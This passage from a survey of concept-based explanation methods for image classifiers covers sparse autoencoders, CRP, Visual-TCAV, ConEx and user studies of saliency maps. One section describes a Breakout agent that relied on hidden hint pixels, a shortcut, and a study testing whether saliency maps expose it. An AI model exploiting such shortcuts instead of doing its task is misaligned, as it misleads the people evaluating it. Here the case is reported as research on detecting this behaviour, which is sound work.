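A sparse autoencoder can also split up a concept that varies continuously. Researchers had found neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and sparse autoencoders divide the orientations even more finely. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that these divisions are parts of a single concept. Their block-sparse featurizers group the directions into blocks and limit how many blocks are active, but let every direction within an active block vary freely.

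A block of two directions could represent a curve at angle $\theta$ with the coefficients $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$, where $r$ is the strength of the curve. A single direction can't separate strength from orientation, because a low coefficient could mean a faint curve or one at another angle. In the actual network, one block responded to curves of every orientation, but its responses formed a more complicated shape than a circle, since about 18% of its variation repeated every 180 degrees.

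On synthetic data made of known curved shapes, the block-sparse methods explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder. Fel and colleagues generated these data from the model their methods assume, so the result shows only that the methods work when that assumption holds. The results on DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, are more informative. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, and blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in the fewest bits.

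The blocks also produced smoother maps than single directions did, without any penalty on neighbouring patches. Some of the fragmentation that Spatial-SAE addresses may therefore come from limiting each concept to one direction.

### Who names a discovered feature?

None of these methods names the concepts it finds. ACE and CRAFT return groups of image pieces, and a person has to decide what the pieces in each group have in common. Different people may choose different words. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe clusters in one word, and on average 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Either label may describe the examples, but the two lead to different predictions about a photograph of someone seen from behind.

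A program can choose the words if the network already connects images with text. CLIP, for example, learned to place pictures and their captions close together in one space. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP's patch activations. The basic way to name a feature is to compare its direction $d_j$ with the text vector $T(v)$ of every word $v$ in a large vocabulary and choose the most similar:

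$$\text{label}_j = \arg\max_v \cos\big(d_j, T(v)\big).$$

This works poorly for specific features, because their autoencoder first encodes a patch with general features and then uses later ones for what remains. A feature for "leatherback turtle" may contain only what distinguishes it from other turtles. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore look for a parent, a feature that is nearly always active in the same patches. They add the parent's direction and the decoder's constant term to the specific feature's direction before searching for a word.

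To check the labels, Wittenmayer and colleagues had people describe, in one or two words, the images that activated a feature most. These descriptions were closer in meaning to the feature's own label than to randomly drawn labels, which is a low standard. They also had a language model judge whether the labels of an image's ten strongest features named things present in the image, and CFM did better than the other methods. But this test can't detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. If a feature responds only to turtle shells, the label "turtle" will pass whenever the rest of the turtle is visible too. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming still needs improvement.

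A more demanding check uses the label to predict the feature's response to new images. For "turtle", the test set should include turtles without visible shells, empty shells, and pictures that activate the feature only weakly, because the strongest examples may not show everything it responds to. Another check is to change only the named property. *Structuring Sparsity* did this for a block in DINOv3 that seemed to represent brightness. It rendered twelve objects while moving the sun around them, and the block's strength followed the measured brightness. This is good evidence for the label, but it does not show that any later prediction depends on the block.

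### What a low reconstruction error leaves open

If a dictionary reconstructs the activations well, it has kept most of the information that the later layers receive. Kůr and colleagues make this precise. Suppose the later layers are such that a change in the activation changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. Then

$$\text{error in the output} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

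where both are root mean squares over the images. With a reconstruction error of 0.1 and $L = 5$, the output error is at most 0.5. Attributions to concepts explain the output that the network gives for the reconstructed activation. If the original score for "shovel" is 0.9 and the reconstruction scores 0.6, the concepts explain the 0.6.

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly and still be useless as an explanation. One could do this by calling each number in the activation a concept, or by rotating these directions at random. Non-negative factorisation doesn't remove the ambiguity. For example, any mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 2) in positive amounts is also a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in positive amounts, so both dictionaries fit such data perfectly but suggest different concepts. The CRAFT study reports that its results varied little between runs, but this consistency doesn't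 show that the network uses those directions.

Better reconstruction can accompany worse concepts. In Spatial-SAE's synthetic tests, three of the four ordinary autoencoders always reconstructed the activations better than the spatial version, but usually recovered the known concepts less well. When the number of active features is limited, an autoencoder can use fewer of them by combining several concepts in one direction. *Structuring Sparsity* found that reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so reconstruction quality couldn't be used to identify the right size for a concept.

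A dictionary with a small average error can also miss something important. When Fel and colleagues made DINOv3's activations coarser, classification hardly suffered until the explained variance fell to about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90%. A dictionary's errors may be less evenly spread than the errors in that test. For example, it could reconstruct nearly everything except a small copyright tag, which adds little to the average error but may determine the predicted class.

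The reconstruction error also doesn't measure whether people can recognise the features. CRAFT tested this by showing participants five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting concepts into finer ones raised these figures to 75% and 67%, though only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. ACE's participants had scored 99% on a similar task, but they answered different questions, so their score doesn't show that ACE's concepts are clearer.

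## How is a pixel map tied to named concepts?

A saliency map can show that a flicker's head mattered, but not whether its colour or its outline did. A TCAV score can show that red matters, but it describes the flicker class as a whole and doesn't show where the network detected red in a particular photograph. A program can connect the two by adding up a finished map's attributions inside labelled regions, by splitting the attribution according to the internal features it passed through, or by finding where a concept's direction is present in the image and combining that with relevance to the class.

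### Adding up attributions inside labelled regions

The simplest program takes a finished saliency map and an image with labelled parts, and sums the attributions $\phi_u$ of all the pixels $u$ in each part $r$:

$$\mathrm{PI}(r) = \sum_{u \in r} \phi_u .$$

Elisha and colleagues used this sum, which they call part importance, in their tests on the cartoon birds of FunnyBirds. The program that renders those birds can label the pixels that belong to each part, such as the beak. In a photograph, a person or a segmentation model has to outline the parts.

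Suppose the attributions sum to 0.6 in the head, 0.3 in the body and 0.1 in the background. Such sums are easy to compare across thousands of images, because the label "head" applies wherever the head appears. However, the label comes from whoever outlined the region, not from the model. If one classifier relies on the head's red colour and another on its shape, the sum for the head can be 0.6 for both. A finer label doesn't solve this, because a region labelled "red stripe" still has a colour, a shape and a position.

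The sum also depends on the size of the region. If a beak covers 500 pixels with an attribution of 0.001 each, its sum is 0.5. A background of 40,000 pixels with an attribution of 0.00002 each sums to 0.8, although each beak pixel has fifty times the attribution. Dividing each sum by the region's area reverses the ranking, so a report should state which version it uses. A property of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, has no region and can't appear in the list.

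### Splitting the relevance by channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced with the flicker example, can separate properties that share the same pixels. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which hands the class score back layer by layer. At a chosen layer, CRP lets only the relevance of one channel continue towards the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $c$ is the chosen channel, unit $i$ receives

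$$R_i(x \mid c) = \sum_{j \in c} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

The sum includes only the units of channel $c$. Below this layer, the program applies the ordinary rule until it reaches the pixels.

Suppose a channel that responds to red spots receives a relevance of 6 from the flicker score, and one that responds to black eyes receives 2. The ordinary map combines them into one bright patch on the head with a total of 8. CRP produces a separate map for each channel, with totals of 6 and 2. If no relevance is lost during propagation, the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary map.

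The concepts here are the network's own channels, so nobody has to collect pictures of red spots beforehand. Somebody still has to work out what each channel responds to, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the channel received the most relevance, and show only the parts that the channel's own map highlights. The two selections can differ because a channel can be highly active without affecting the output. For a group of channels that responded to a watermark, the most activating images suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant ones showed that the network used the channels for written characters.

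For the flicker, they identified channels for red spots and black eyes on the head, dots on the torso, and elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed the most, but someone looking at the ordinary map could easily have missed this because the head was the brightest area. The "red spot" channel was also the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe.

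A photograph from the class "safe" (a strongbox) contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues set the activations of the 20 most relevant channels at the watermark to zero, one after another. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network still recognised the safe without those channels. One of the channels also responded to similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. In other classes it detected a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could damage legitimate predictions.

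Another of their examples shows that a concept's location doesn't establish its role. Several channels of one network responded to buttons and activated in much the same places in a photograph of a remote control. Yet the channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", while a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly the opposite.

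CRP works best if each channel represents one recognisable property. Achtibat and colleagues treat channels this way in most of their experiments, but they acknowledge that a concept generally involves a set of channels. They also chose names such as "red spot" by interpreting the example images themselves. The amounts of relevance depend on the rule for dividing it. In the watermark tests on cats and dogs, two variants of relevance propagation highlighted the watermark even in a network that had learned to ignore it. Splitting such a map by channel wouldn't remove the error, but it would show which features the error passed through.

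### Locating a concept direction in the image

A user who wants to know about "red" in particular can start from its concept activation vector (CAV). De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, compute the CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions. This leaves one weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$, wherever the concept appeared in the example pictures. If $F_i(u)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $u$, the concept map is

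$$M(u) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i\, F_i(u)\Big).$$

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and the weights for "red" are (2, −1). The activations are (3, 1) at the flicker's head, (1, 2) at its wing and (0, 3) on the branch. The weighted sums are 5, 0 and −3. Negative sums are set to 0, so the map is 5 at the head and 0 elsewhere. The program then rescales the map so that typical values for the negative example pictures become 0 and typical values for the positive ones become 1.

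This map is useful for checking the CAV. If a map for "striped" highlights the grass around a zebra, the CAV probably reflects something about grass in the example pictures. But the map is the same for every class, because its formula doesn't include a class score. It shows where the layer's activations resemble the concept, even if the later layers don't use them.

To bring in the class, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline. This gives an attribution to each channel at each position. They keep the positive ones and rescale them to obtain $\hat g_i(u)$, whose total reflects how far the class logit exceeds its baseline value compared with the other classes. They also set the negative channel weights to zero and divide the rest by the largest to get $\hat p_i$. With $\hat M$ for the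 rescaled concept map, the attribution of the concept is

$$a = \sum_u \hat M(u) \sum_i \hat p_i\, \hat g_i(u).$$

At the flicker's head, the rescaled weights are (1, 0). If the two channels have attributions of 0.2 and 0.1 there and $\hat M$ is 1, the head adds 0.2 to the attribution of "red".

In one example from De Santis and colleagues, a network labelled an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. They warn that the attributions don't divide the score into separate shares, since the method can credit concepts such as "car" and "wheel" for the same activations. The other concepts in the ox example could therefore also add up to more than half. The method also drops negative attributions, so it can't show that a concept counted against the class.

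They tested the method with planted tags on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square, such as "T" for taxi, placed at random. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures, and then put the wrong tags on the test pictures. This is a stronger check than the original TCAV experiment, which only removed the captions. Cucumbers with a false "T" were often classified as taxis, even by networks trained with few tags.

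The attributions mostly followed the accuracies. As the cucumbers became harder to recognise behind a false "T", the attribution of "cucumber" fell and that of the tag rose. Ordinary TCAV scores were high for both the objects and the tags in the networks trained with tags, because they count only the sign of each sensitivity. The "Z" tag for zebras received an attribution near zero in the network trained on fully tagged pictures. This was correct, since that network classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. But its evidence was the absence of those tags, which a map of where a concept appears can't show. The experiment used one network for each share of tags, so it doesn't show how much the attributions vary between training runs.

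### ConEx step by step

Visual-TCAV tests only concepts for which a user has collected example pictures. Elisha and colleagues designed ConEx to propose concepts and find the examples automatically.

The language model GPT-4o first lists visible attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak", "yellow legs" and "s-shaped neck" for the green heron. The segmentation model GroundedSAM then searches the class's images for each attribute and outlines it where it is found. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and whose outlined regions cover enough of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

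The CAV for concept $k$, written $v_k$, is again a difference of means, here between the activations of 100 regions that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts.

Cutting out a beak and filling the rest of the image with grey would create artificial edges in the activations. In a convolutional network, ConEx therefore passes the outline through the layers with the image and keeps only activations that come from pixels inside it. CAVs from outlined regions matched their concepts better than CAVs from whole images, presumably because the regions contained less background.

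As in Visual-TCAV, the program averages the CAV over positions, which gives a weight $v_{k,h}$ for each channel $h$. If $A_h(u)$ is the channel's activation at position $u$, the concept map is

$$M_k(u) = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{1}{m_k}\max\big(0,\ \textstyle\sum_h v_{k,h} A_h(u)\big)\Big),$$

where $m_k$ is the largest value of the same sum for the average positive example. The program then multiplies this map by the relevance $S_h^c(u)$ that layer-wise relevance propagation gives to the channels for class $c$:

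$$I_k^c(u) = M_k(u)\sum_h \max(0, v_{k,h})\, S_h^c(u).$$

The product is large only where the concept is present and its channels are relevant to the class. If the concept is yellow, a yellow beak gets a low value when the later layers don't use yellow. A patch of sky that is relevant to the class also gets a low value, because it isn't yellow.

Finally, the program measures how much each concept matters to this image. It sets the region where $M_k$ is above its mean to zero, runs the model again and computes the relative drop in the class probability:

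$$w_k^c = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus k)}{p_c(x)} .$$

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the maps for all of the class's concepts, $\sum_k w_k^c\, I_k^c(u)$. Suppose zeroing the red stripe lowers the flicker probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and zeroing the black eye lowers it to 0.81. The weights are then 0.33 and 0.1. At a position where the two importance maps have values of 0.4 and 0.2, the saliency map has a value of 0.33 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15.

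The last step is occlusion with a black baseline, so it has the same weaknesses. For the horse classifier that accepts either a mane or a tag, both weights would be zero, and the final map would be blank even though each concept's importance map was bright. A weight can also be negative, as it would be for the aerial photograph in which blacking out farmland made "agricultural land" more likely.

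The weights also can't distinguish properties that share a region. If "red" and "striped" both highlight the same patch of the head, the program blacks out nearly the same pixels for both and measures nearly the same drop. Only the CAVs and the relevance can then distinguish the two concepts.

### How well ConEx performs

The table gives results for a ResNet50, with the strongest competitor in each test. For deletion, lower is better.

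| Test | ConEx | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, ImageNet | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| FunnyBirds, finding the relevant parts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| FunnyBirds, ranking the parts | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| FunnyBirds, distinguishing classes | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept insertion | 51.2 | 48.2 |
| Concept deletion | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Match between CAV and concept | 0.68 | 0.56 |
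| Match between CAV and class | 28.0 | 23.0 |

ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores in all nine combinations of three datasets and three convolutional networks. In the ImageNet comparison in the table, RISE scored 54.0 for insertion and 13.3 for deletion. ConEx led the runner-up, a method that integrates gradients along a path, by only about 0.5 to 1.3 points for insertion. On a smaller sample of images, stricter or looser concept filters lowered the ConEx insertion score to 57.4 and 56.8, a larger change than its lead over the runner-up. Elisha and colleagues also replaced pixels with noise, blur and patches from other images instead of black, and ConEx stayed ahead. That supports the ranking of the methods, but the map for a single image could still change with the fill.

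On FunnyBirds, ConEx received the five body parts as its concepts, which suits a test that scores explanations part by part. Its ranking score of 0.64 was the highest of the six methods compared. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between the parts' attributions and the effects of removing those parts.

Elisha and colleagues interpret the insertion and deletion scores as evidence that the maps leave out spurious correlations. But if a classifier relies on a copyright tag, its map should include the tag. A language model that lists the visible attributes of a horse is unlikely to mention a photographer's tag, and the coverage filter favours regions on the animal. ConEx could therefore produce a map of manes and hooves for a classifier that relies on the tag, which is the kind of model people most want to detect.

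Elisha and colleagues measured concept quality with concept insertion and deletion, which restore or mask whole concepts in order of importance, and with two measures of their own. Vector-concept match is the average cosine similarity between a CAV and the activations of new regions that show the concept. Concept-class match is the average cosine similarity between the CAVs of a class's concepts and the gradient of the class logit, which they apparently multiplied by 100 in their results.

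Both measures are reasonable but incomplete tests. A CAV for "red" that also matches orange and brown regions can have a high vector-concept match, because the measure doesn't include regions without the concept. Concept-class match is higher when the concepts raise the class score. If the language model lists "yellow legs" for the heron but the network doesn't use legs, a correct CAV for yellow legs lowers the result. The measure therefore partly tests whether the network uses the concepts that the language model lists.

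Elisha and colleagues also asked 58 people to match an image with one highlighted concept to the correct explanation among five candidates. Participants chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE, which clusters pieces of photographs, and 34% with MCD, another discovery method. They could select up to three candidates or none, so guessing wouldn't give exactly 20%. Participants found 70% of the ConEx concepts recognisable, compared with 62% for MCD and 50% for ACE. Their short descriptions of a ConEx concept were also more alike, and overlapped less with their descriptions of other concepts from the same class.

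Concepts that start as phrases such as "yellow beak" should be easier to recognise than clusters that a program found without using words. The study confirms this, but the participants matched pictures of concepts and didn't predict anything about the network. Their answers therefore measure how recognisable the concepts are, not how faithful the maps are.

ConEx can build CAVs for vision transformers and rank concepts for a whole class, but it can't produce local maps for them. A transformer's attention layers exchange information between distant patches, so the vector at the position of the beak may also describe the eye, the branch or the whole scene. De Santis and colleagues left transformers to future work for the same reason.

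### Where a feature is active and what activates it

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show how far apart the two locations can be. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP vision transformer. People usually interpret an autoencoder feature by looking at the patches where it is strongest. One feature, which the researchers labelled "despair", appeared in pictures that combined spilled pills with a frowning face, but it was strongest on a patch of background floor.

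Han and colleagues' method, CaFE (causal feature explanation), explains the feature's value at its strongest patch by sending relevance back from that value through the autoencoder and the transformer to the input patches. For "despair", most of the relevance landed on the pills. In an insertion test, the feature's value recovered faster when they restored patches in order of relevance than when they started with the patches where the feature was strongest.

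They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. In the early layers, the strongest patches nearly always matched the patches that received the relevance. Mismatches were most common in layer 22, affecting about 14% of the features. The true figure is uncertain because they judged mismatches by eye and treated CaFE's own maps as correct.

In a follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) describe a feature for "three". Its strongest patches seemed arbitrary, but the relevance fell on three round objects in one picture, on two dogs and a person in another, and on the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Some features belong to the transformer's class token, which has no location in the image, so they have no strongest patch to display. For one of these, the relevance fell on green areas throughout the picture.

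The follow-up is more cautious than the first paper, using the term "attributional evidence" where the first referred to causes, and treating insertion as a proxy. This is more accurate, because relevance propagation divides a value by a rule and doesn't measure what happens when the pills disappear. Blank images with a few patches are also out-of-distribution. A more direct test would be to edit out the pills, leave the floor unchanged and see whether "despair" drops, then do the reverse.

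The same test would work for a concept map from Visual-TCAV or ConEx. A perturbation method can cover different parts of the photograph and use the concept's strength, $\sum_h v_{k,h} A_h(u)$ at the brightest position, as the output it measures. If the strength of "yellow beak" falls when the beak is covered, the map is bright in the right place. If it falls more when the branch is covered, the map shows where the concept is activated but not which part of the photograph caused the activation.

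### Concepts learned patch by patch

CFM, the language-aligned concept model of Wittenmayer and colleagues, applies its sparse autoencoder to each image patch separately. Each feature therefore has a strength at every patch, and these strengths form a heatmap of where the concept appears. Before applying the autoencoder, CFM smooths the CLIP activations by averaging patches that another network, DINO, treats as similar.

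Wittenmayer and colleagues measure localisation by comparing each feature's active area with parts that people have outlined. They use intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a feature is active on 30 patches and a wing covers 20, with 15 in common, the union is 35 patches and the score is 15/35, or 43%. A feature's localisation is its score for the best-matching part. CFM scored 44% on a collection of annotated object parts and 45% on one of annotated objects and backgrounds, and did better than both earlier methods in the comparison.

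Choosing the best-matching part for each feature afterwards raises the score. Two other measures are stricter. Consistency measures whether a feature matches the same part from image to image. CFM scored only 15% and 13% on it, but still beat the other methods. Impurity measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different parts. To avoid depending on outlined parts, Wittenmayer and colleagues also used a separate vision network to check whether the areas a feature highlights are similar, and CFM again came first.

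These measures show whether a feature is active on a recognisable thing, but not whether that thing activates it. A "wing" feature that is active on the wing but responds to the bird's head could score perfectly. CFM's smoothing may make it harder to separate where a feature is active from the part of the image that activates it, because it mixes information from similar patches. Applying CaFE to CFM's features would help check this.

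An autoencoder can also be trained to locate concepts. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains part of an autoencoder to predict whether each concept in a list is present and which region it covers. A vision-language model supplies the labels for presence, and a segmentation model supplies the outlines. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the activations of a face classifier from facial concepts alone, the error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large in the background as in the face. For a comparable method without outlines, the two errors were about equal. This shows that the concepts mainly carry information about the face. But the autoencoder predicts each outline from a single summary of the concept's evidence across the image, so it could place "beard" correctly by recognising a man's face. Ding and colleagues also tested only earlier layers because the deeper ones no longer kept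 clear locations.

### Models that predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and then uses only those predictions to choose the class. *SL-CBM* (2026) defines it as a pair of functions, $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^C$ from the image to $C$ concept scores and $g: \mathbb{R}^C \to \mathbb{R}^K$ from those scores to $K$ classes. The image can affect the class only through the concept scores, so a user can change the score for "red stripe" and see exactly how the prediction changes. But $f$ is usually an ordinary network, which can infer a concept from anything in the picture. If birds with yellow legs nearly always have a certain kind of head, $f$ can correctly predict the leg colour from the head. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), saliency maps for "wing" covered the whole bird, and maps for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards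 a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar maps even for correctly predicted concepts, with the bird's eye often the most important area. These maps alone don't prove that $f$ used the wrong evidence, because existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for these models, as the 2021 paper notes. *SL-CBM* adds a map for each concept inside the model and trains it to preserve the concept's location. To check such a map, one could repaint the legs and see whether the score for "leg color" changes.

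## Do these explanations help people understand a model?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. Researchers measure usefulness in three ways. They ask people what they think of an explanation, such as whether they trust it. They test whether people can read it, for example by asking which class a heatmap refers to. Or they give people a task, such as predicting the model's output or finding its mistakes, and compare their results with those of people who saw no explanation. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

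### Trust in clearer maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors, and the third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the activations. The students saw maps for 20 pictures, half of clothing and half small photographs, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

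| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The network whose maps inspired the most trust made about twice as many errors on normal images as the one whose maps inspired the least. It deserved more trust in one respect, because it resisted deliberate tampering much better, but nobody could have learned this from the maps. The maps' faithfulness, measured with ROAD, improved by at most 0.04 on these two datasets. The students praised the top-rated maps for being less noisy and matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility. The study shows that people prefer the maps this kind of training produces, but it can't show that the maps help anyone, because the students never had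 to predict or correct anything.

People may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants, on four kinds of visual explanation. On average, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after a task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still wanted explanations, and would choose a model without them only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9% higher for a high-risk use such as driving.

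### Naming the class a map refers to

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied maps for models that connect images with text, such as CLIP. The user enters a word, and the map should show where the model finds it. But a map for "sheep" may highlight a dog in a picture without any sheep, because the model represents related words by similar vectors. If the vectors have length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

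$$t_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; t_{\text{dog}} + r,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to $t_{\text{dog}}$. Many map methods are roughly linear in the text vector, so the map for "sheep" contains the map for "dog" multiplied by $\cos\theta$. For the names of the ImageNet classes, this cosine averages 0.59. Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), removes what the word's vector shares with the vectors of related words before it computes the map.

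Two hundred people saw heatmaps from five methods, with and without OSP. Every picture contained at least two kinds of object. Participants didn't know which word each map was for, and chose between two of the objects and "none of them". OSP significantly improved their accuracy, their confidence and their ratings of the maps, although the choice of method accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in accuracy as OSP did.

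This study tests whether people can read the maps, which ratings don't show. But the correct answer was the word that the researchers had entered, so a program that ignored the model and outlined the named object would have done very well. CLIP's score for "sheep" also depends on the whole vector, including the part shared with "dog", so a dog in the image may raise that score, and the clearer map may hide this. Bilgiç and colleagues therefore ran insertion and deletion tests with the original vectors. The test scores changed little, mostly for the better, so OSP at least didn't make the maps noticeably less faithful.

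A map that is faithful by construction can also be hard to read. BagNet, one of the classifiers in *HIVE*, adds up evidence from small patches of the image and predicts the class with the largest total. Its heatmaps show exactly this evidence. Participants saw the heatmaps for four bird species and had to say which species the model had predicted, so they only needed to find the map with the most red. They succeeded 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

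*HIVE* also included ProtoTree, a classifier that compares parts of an image with patches from its training pictures. Participants rated how similar the parts and patches looked, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people differ widely when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also points out that *HIVE* hid the model's similarity values from participants, so they couldn't follow how the model reached its decision.

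### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's output on new images. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each. They then predicted its output on seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole procedure twice with other images. Hiding the maps during the test is important, because a map could otherwise give away the answer without explaining anything, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. After $K$ training images, the usefulness of a method is

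$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants in eight groups. In one, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and the last used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table shows the scores over all three sessions.

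| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Maps clearly helped people discover that the classifier relied on the background. In the last session, participants trained without maps correctly predicted 63% of its outputs, while those trained with occlusion maps predicted 78% and those trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84%. SmoothGrad also gave a statistically significant improvement. For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave smaller but significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes.

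Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would help. If anything, the methods with better deletion scores were less useful, although the scores may be unreliable because they depend so much on the baseline. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the important features are but not what they are. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But this pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

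If this explanation is right, concepts should help where heatmaps fail, but the evidence is mixed. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with synthetic images in which people had to identify the features that biased a classifier. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped them more than no explanation. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, forewarned people clearly rejected the faulty classifiers only when they saw TCAV explanations, but they only gave a recommendation and didn't have to predict anything. ConEx's user study tested only whether people recognised the concepts. One could compare the two kinds of explanation directly by repeating the fox task with one group that sees heatmaps and another that sees scores for concepts such as "large ears" and "black legs".

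### Spotting an agent that cheats

Greydanus and colleagues also found that saliency maps can reveal a shortcut. They trained one Breakout agent with extra pixels at the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent would make, and a control agent with random pixels in the same place. Both agents played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. They asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy, first after a video without saliency maps and then after the same video with them.

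| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 68% of the students also said the cheating agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Without them, the same share had said it relied on the ball.

This is an improvement on an important task, but the study tested only two agents in one game. Every student also saw the videos without maps first, so some of the gain could come from watching the game a second time. Showing one group the maps and another group the same videos again without maps would separate the two effects. The hints also had a fixed place on the screen, away from the ball and the paddle, and the snow behind the wolves was separate from the animal too. Neither result therefore shows that people would notice a cue that occupies the same pixels as legitimate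 evidence.

### Judging whether a prediction is correct

People often want to know whether to accept a model's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 people without special expertise an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked them to judge whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a perturbation method, extremal perturbations.

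| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the heatmaps were not significant. On the dog images, people who saw extremal perturbations did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's confidence. The test deliberately included wrong labels for two thirds of the images, half of those because of adversarial changes to the image, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. Every group judging dog breeds did worse than that.

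Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for a normal mix of images without adversarial changes. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and its confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. The heatmap that ignored the classifier also raised accuracy well above the program's, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object, which requires no information about the model. For dog breeds, the program reached 81.1%, the heatmap groups did worse, and the group shown similar training images reached 82.9%.

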